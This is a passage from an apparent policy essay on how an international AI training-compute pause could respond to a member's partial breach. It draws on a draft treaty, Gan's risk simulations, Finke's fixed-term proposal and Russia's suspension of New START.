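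The US and China have begun to deal with this danger, but so far they have only agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue on AI would meet by November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help a member explain a step before others misread it, but the others would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

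Finally, the others might use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival. It describes a ladder of responses that begins with spying. Next come covert attacks that spoil training runs or make chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and then physical strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

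Large-scale destruction would be a poor response to a small step. Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's data centres, chip factories and robots, but Forethought doubts that governments would do so even in response to a full breakout. Racing would do a government less harm, because a government that attacked would expect to lose most of its own economy to retaliation, and the country that broke out might already have copied its model elsewhere.

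Covert sabotage is a more plausible response to a run slightly above the cap. The member would have announced the run and let inspectors in, so everyone would know where and when it was training. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help attackers hide their sabotage. Sabotage might stop the run without an open conflict, but it could also persuade the member to hide the next one or to take a larger step. After the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

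### When the pause has served its purpose

A member that wants to end the pause may be right. Gan's simulations, in which both countries continue their safety research, show how the benefit of waiting could run out:

| Length of joint pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

The first year removes 53 percentage points of risk, but the fourth removes less than one. By then, the loss from going without better AI could easily be greater than the benefit of another year's safety research.

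These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the top level of capability, for example because it can then protect the world from the other country's AI. The members might dispute this. If the second country's development stays dangerous, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent risk, compared with 99 per cent for a race. Two governments could accept the same safety research and still disagree about whether the pause had achieved its purpose.

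If the other members agreed that the safety methods worked, they would lose almost nothing by allowing a restart, and the member that wanted one would not need to pressure them. If they honestly disagreed, pressure would not address their reason for refusing. They would need evidence that the methods worked, and a breach would mainly show how badly the member wanted to restart. The member could show that it was sincere by accepting sanctions, but an overconfident government might accept them just as readily. A training run under inspection could produce better evidence if the methods kept a stronger model under control, but it would mean taking the risk that the members had paused to avoid.

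Pressure is better justified if the other members know that the pause has served its purpose but prolong it for their own advantage. A leader might want to preserve its lead, or a follower might want time to build more chips. The member could remove that advantage by taking limited steps, which would give the others less reason to hold out.

The member could also be right that the pause should end soon even though AI is still dangerous. In Gan's example, the two countries cannot sustain the pause beyond month 18.9, and Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart as one solution. A joint restart planned for month 18 would be better than a collapse at month 24. As that date approached, the others would gain less from continuing the pause, so they would lose less by conceding. If the value of continuing fell from 10 to 8 while a joint restart stayed at 7 and a collapse at 4, the tactic could work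 with an irreversible share of up to three-quarters. But the members would also have less time to agree on terms. A leader that could once have let six 60-day deadlines pass before the follower caught up could now let only three pass.

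## How an AI agreement could answer a partial breach

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives members several ways to respond to a forbidden training run, from a written question to a military strike. These responses work better against a hidden programme than against a powerful member that openly exceeds the cap slightly and offers to stop.

### One announced run under the draft

Suppose the United States or China announces a run of $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, 50% above the cap, on 10,000 H100 chips. The other country's inspectors refuse to approve it, and the operator starts anyway. The draft requires a government that discovers such a run on its territory to report and halt it, but that doesn't help when the government itself ordered the run.

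Article XI lets any member raise a formal concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days, rather than the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, because AI changes quickly. Even so, a run of this size would be halfway to the cap after 36 hours and past it before the explanation was due.

With 60 days' warning, the others could raise their concern and get both replies before training began. But an explanation adds little when the member has already announced what it is doing and why. The Executive Council then has to decide how to respond, and article XI gives it no deadline.

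If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under article XII. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. For a training run that stopped at $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, extra monitoring would be a proportionate response, and the Council could lift it later.

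Under article XII, any member may use force without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits. The draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the cap has that aim. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies it must follow milder measures such as sanctions. A government could call a five-day run an emergency because sanctions would take too long to stop it, but it would struggle to show that bombing a data centre was a proportionate response to such a small run.

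A state that uses force must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended. The breaching member therefore has good reason to end that work when it said it would, and to let inspectors confirm that it has.

### A council of two

The United States and China, the Council's two initial members, must both agree to its "proactive" decisions. The draft does not define that word or make clear whether it covers finding a violation. If it does, either country could block a finding against itself. It could also veto an order from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would carry out the agreement, to pause the run. The draft's graded penalties would therefore work best against smaller states, the members least able to train a frontier model.

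Taking away the accused member's vote would not solve the problem, because its accuser would then be the only judge. Adding more members to the Council might help. An independent panel might also help if the agreement specified how to choose it, which the JCPOA did not do for its advisory board.

Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions by requiring a vote to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could similarly impose extra monitoring as soon as inspectors confirmed a run above the cap. The monitoring would need an end date, because otherwise the accuser could refuse ever to lift it.

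The draft does let each of the two powers take some milder measures alone. Either government could refuse to approve the other's medium-sized runs ($10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP) until the other government had sealed the forbidden model. Either could also veto the Technical Body's approval of chip transfers. A government that had already ignored one refusal might ignore another, but its companies would lose their legal route to medium-sized runs and new chips. The draft does not present these measures as penalties, and a government could use them just as easily to hold back a competitor that had done nothing wrong.

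### Leaving, or waiting for the limits to loosen

A member that wants to leave must cite extraordinary events and give 12 months' notice under article XV. During that year it must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The other members may still take protective actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues made leaving difficult because one departure could start a race.

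The clause also makes a staged breach more attractive relative to withdrawal. A member that leaves loses nearly all its computing power, while one that stays and exceeds the cap keeps its chips, its seat on the Council and its veto. The draft offers few other ways to loosen the limits. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and it must hold a review conference every three years, but the conference does not have to decide whether to relax any of them.

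Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement to cap training compute and a new organisation that would use those years to work out the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

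Members could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would still have time to leave and stay ahead. A member that announced a breach 60 days in advance would give half the notice Finke requires for leaving, and a sixth of what the draft treaty requires.

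A fixed term would remove much of the motive for a staged breach late in the agreement. If the agreement ends unless everyone agrees to extend it, a member that wants it to end only has to wait, and the members that want more time have to offer it something in return. But that member could still threaten to refuse an extension, which would pressure the others without breaking any rule. A member that wants to restart in the second year also might not be willing to wait three more.

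People would also prepare for the end date. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years getting ready, and that interest groups would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. A member would be especially tempted to restart forbidden research a year early, because the other members would have only a year of the pause left to protect and the member would keep what it learned.

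If the pause ended when safety conditions were met, members would find its end date harder to plan around. Finke considers progress in safety and preparedness the most accurate guide to whether AI is still dangerous, but harder to verify than a date. A member could announce that the conditions had been met and claim the right to start training, much as Iran claimed a right under paragraph 36.

Finke also envisions raising the cap in several steps. Less would then depend on any single date, and the other members could penalize a breach by postponing the breaching member's next increase.

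### Russia's suspension of New START

The United States and Russia have tested a matched response to a partial breach. New START, their 2010 nuclear treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged data to check these limits.

*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes how Russia gave up these checks in stages. In August 2022, a day after the United States asked to resume inspections, Russia exempted all its sites from them. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing from it.

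| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Inspections from August 2022; commission meetings from November 2022; data and notifications from February 2023 | Data from March 2023; notifications, inspectors' visas and missile-test telemetry from June 2023 |
| Kept, or promised to keep | The limits on weapons; notice of missile launches | The limits on weapons; notice of missile launches and major exercises |

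Russia claimed that the United States had committed a material breach and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and described its own measures as countermeasures. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls them proportionate and reversible. The United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

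Some of these countermeasures did Russia little harm. It had not asked to send an inspection team since February 2020, so it lost nothing immediately when Washington revoked its inspectors' visas. Withholding telemetry also had little effect, because the treaty required telemetry only as part of an agreed exchange, and Russia was refusing to meet to agree on one.

The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin would resume New START only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Washington did not meet these conditions, and Russia did not return to compliance. The association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that Russia refused to change course in talks held around the time of the June countermeasures.

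The weapons limits mostly held, but Washington became less certain of Russia's compliance. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty without eliminating it.

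In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) calls this a serious departure from Russia's position in 2023, when it refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

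Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that Russia promised to observe the limits for as long as the United States did. According to RFE/RL, an American official told a Washington audience that month that he knew of no such agreement. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association criticises them in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) for still not having begun negotiations on new limits.

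The American response may have helped prevent a wider breach, since the United States kept to the limits that mattered most and gave Russia a reason to do the same. But Russia had promised to observe those limits before the United States took any countermeasures, so the response cannot explain that promise. The treaty had an expiry date, and once neither side was willing to accept the burdens of full compliance, both could wait for it to end.

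Russia dropped the inspections but promised to keep to the limits, the opposite of what Iran did in 2019. Copying Russia would be more dangerous in an AI pause, because American intelligence could rule out a large Russian build-up without inspectors but could not easily detect forbidden training inside a data centre. If both sides sent the inspectors home, each would have to guess whether the other was still complying.

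### Four ways to respond

| Response | Breach it best deters | Main cost | How it could fail or be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach ends the agreement | A large run by a member that values the pause | The whole pause | The others ignore small breaches; a member that wants a race breaches on purpose |
| Matched and reversible response | A run slightly above the cap | Lost trade, or less information about each other | A lasting stalemate, or escalation |
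| Permitted partial suspension with notice | Hidden training and the exclusion of inspectors | A limited gain in capability | Members stretch the exception or use it repeatedly |
| Shared control of chips or weights | A large run, or the continuation of a halted one | Dependence on the other members | A partner uses its control as leverage |

A threat to end the agreement over any breach would deter small breaches if members believed it. But in the bargaining model used for Iran, a breach of 0.1 leaves the other members 1.2 worse off, and ending the agreement in response would leave them another 4.8 worse off. They would probably tolerate the breach, and the member could then try a slightly larger one. The threat also wouldn't deter a member that would already rather race than pause. A penalty that fell only on the breaching member, as snapback did on Iran, would avoid this problem.

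A proportionate response to a breach is easier to believe because the other parties give up less by carrying it out. They could suspend chip sales or approvals for medium-sized training runs, and say exactly what would restore them. They need not copy the breach, because answering a forbidden run with another would increase the danger for everyone, and closing data centres to inspectors would leave both sides less informed.

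Even a well-chosen response could end in stalemate, as happened under New START. The number of warheads stayed roughly the same during that stalemate over inspections, but a member of an AI agreement would get closer to a decisive lead if it kept training during one. The other members would therefore need to increase the penalty if the training continued, and the member might respond with a larger training run.

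A permitted suspension would let a dissatisfied member do something limited and legal before it tried anything worse. For example, an agreement could allow each member one training run of up to $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP a year, with 60 days' notice, inspectors present and the weights sealed afterwards. The agreement would have to limit compute as well as time, because 60 days of unrestricted training on 10,000 H100s would use ten times that amount.

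Permitting a suspension would give members less reason to hide a training run above the cap, but it would also make such runs normal. If every member used its allowance, the cap would effectively double. A permitted run would also put little pressure on other members, so a member that wanted to end the pause might use its allowance and then go further.

A member might stretch such a clause, as Russia did with New START in 2022. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions from inspection, which the United States understood to cover specific problems at specific sites, but Russia exempted all its sites at once. An AI agreement could reduce that risk by listing the duties members may suspend and keeping off the list those whose breach is hardest to undo, such as inspections and the limits on research.

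Shared control would physically prevent a large training run instead of punishing it afterwards. Scher and colleagues suggest several versions as possible additions to their draft agreement. In one, American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. In another, new chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Using a permanent switch would be far too drastic an answer to a small breach, but countries could let licences lapse for a few chips at a time and renew them after a settlement.

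Licences could also give every member a new form of graduated noncompliance. A government that wanted a concession could renew the licences for only 90 per cent of its partner's chips one month and 80 per cent the next, even if the partner had kept every rule. Since the same chips might run hospitals and businesses, the partner would feel the pressure quickly. An agreement could require renewal unless inspectors had confirmed a breach, but a determined government could still refuse.

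The technology may not be ready when governments need it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods still needed years of development. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Finke assumes that members cannot stop each other's chips at all, and that their main reason to comply is concern for their reputation.

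None of these controls would stop researchers from working on forbidden methods with fewer chips than the licensing limit. The other members could respond with sanctions or by postponing the member's next increase in the training cap, but they would first have to establish that the research had taken place. The draft's rules might let the United States or China veto that finding if it were the accused.
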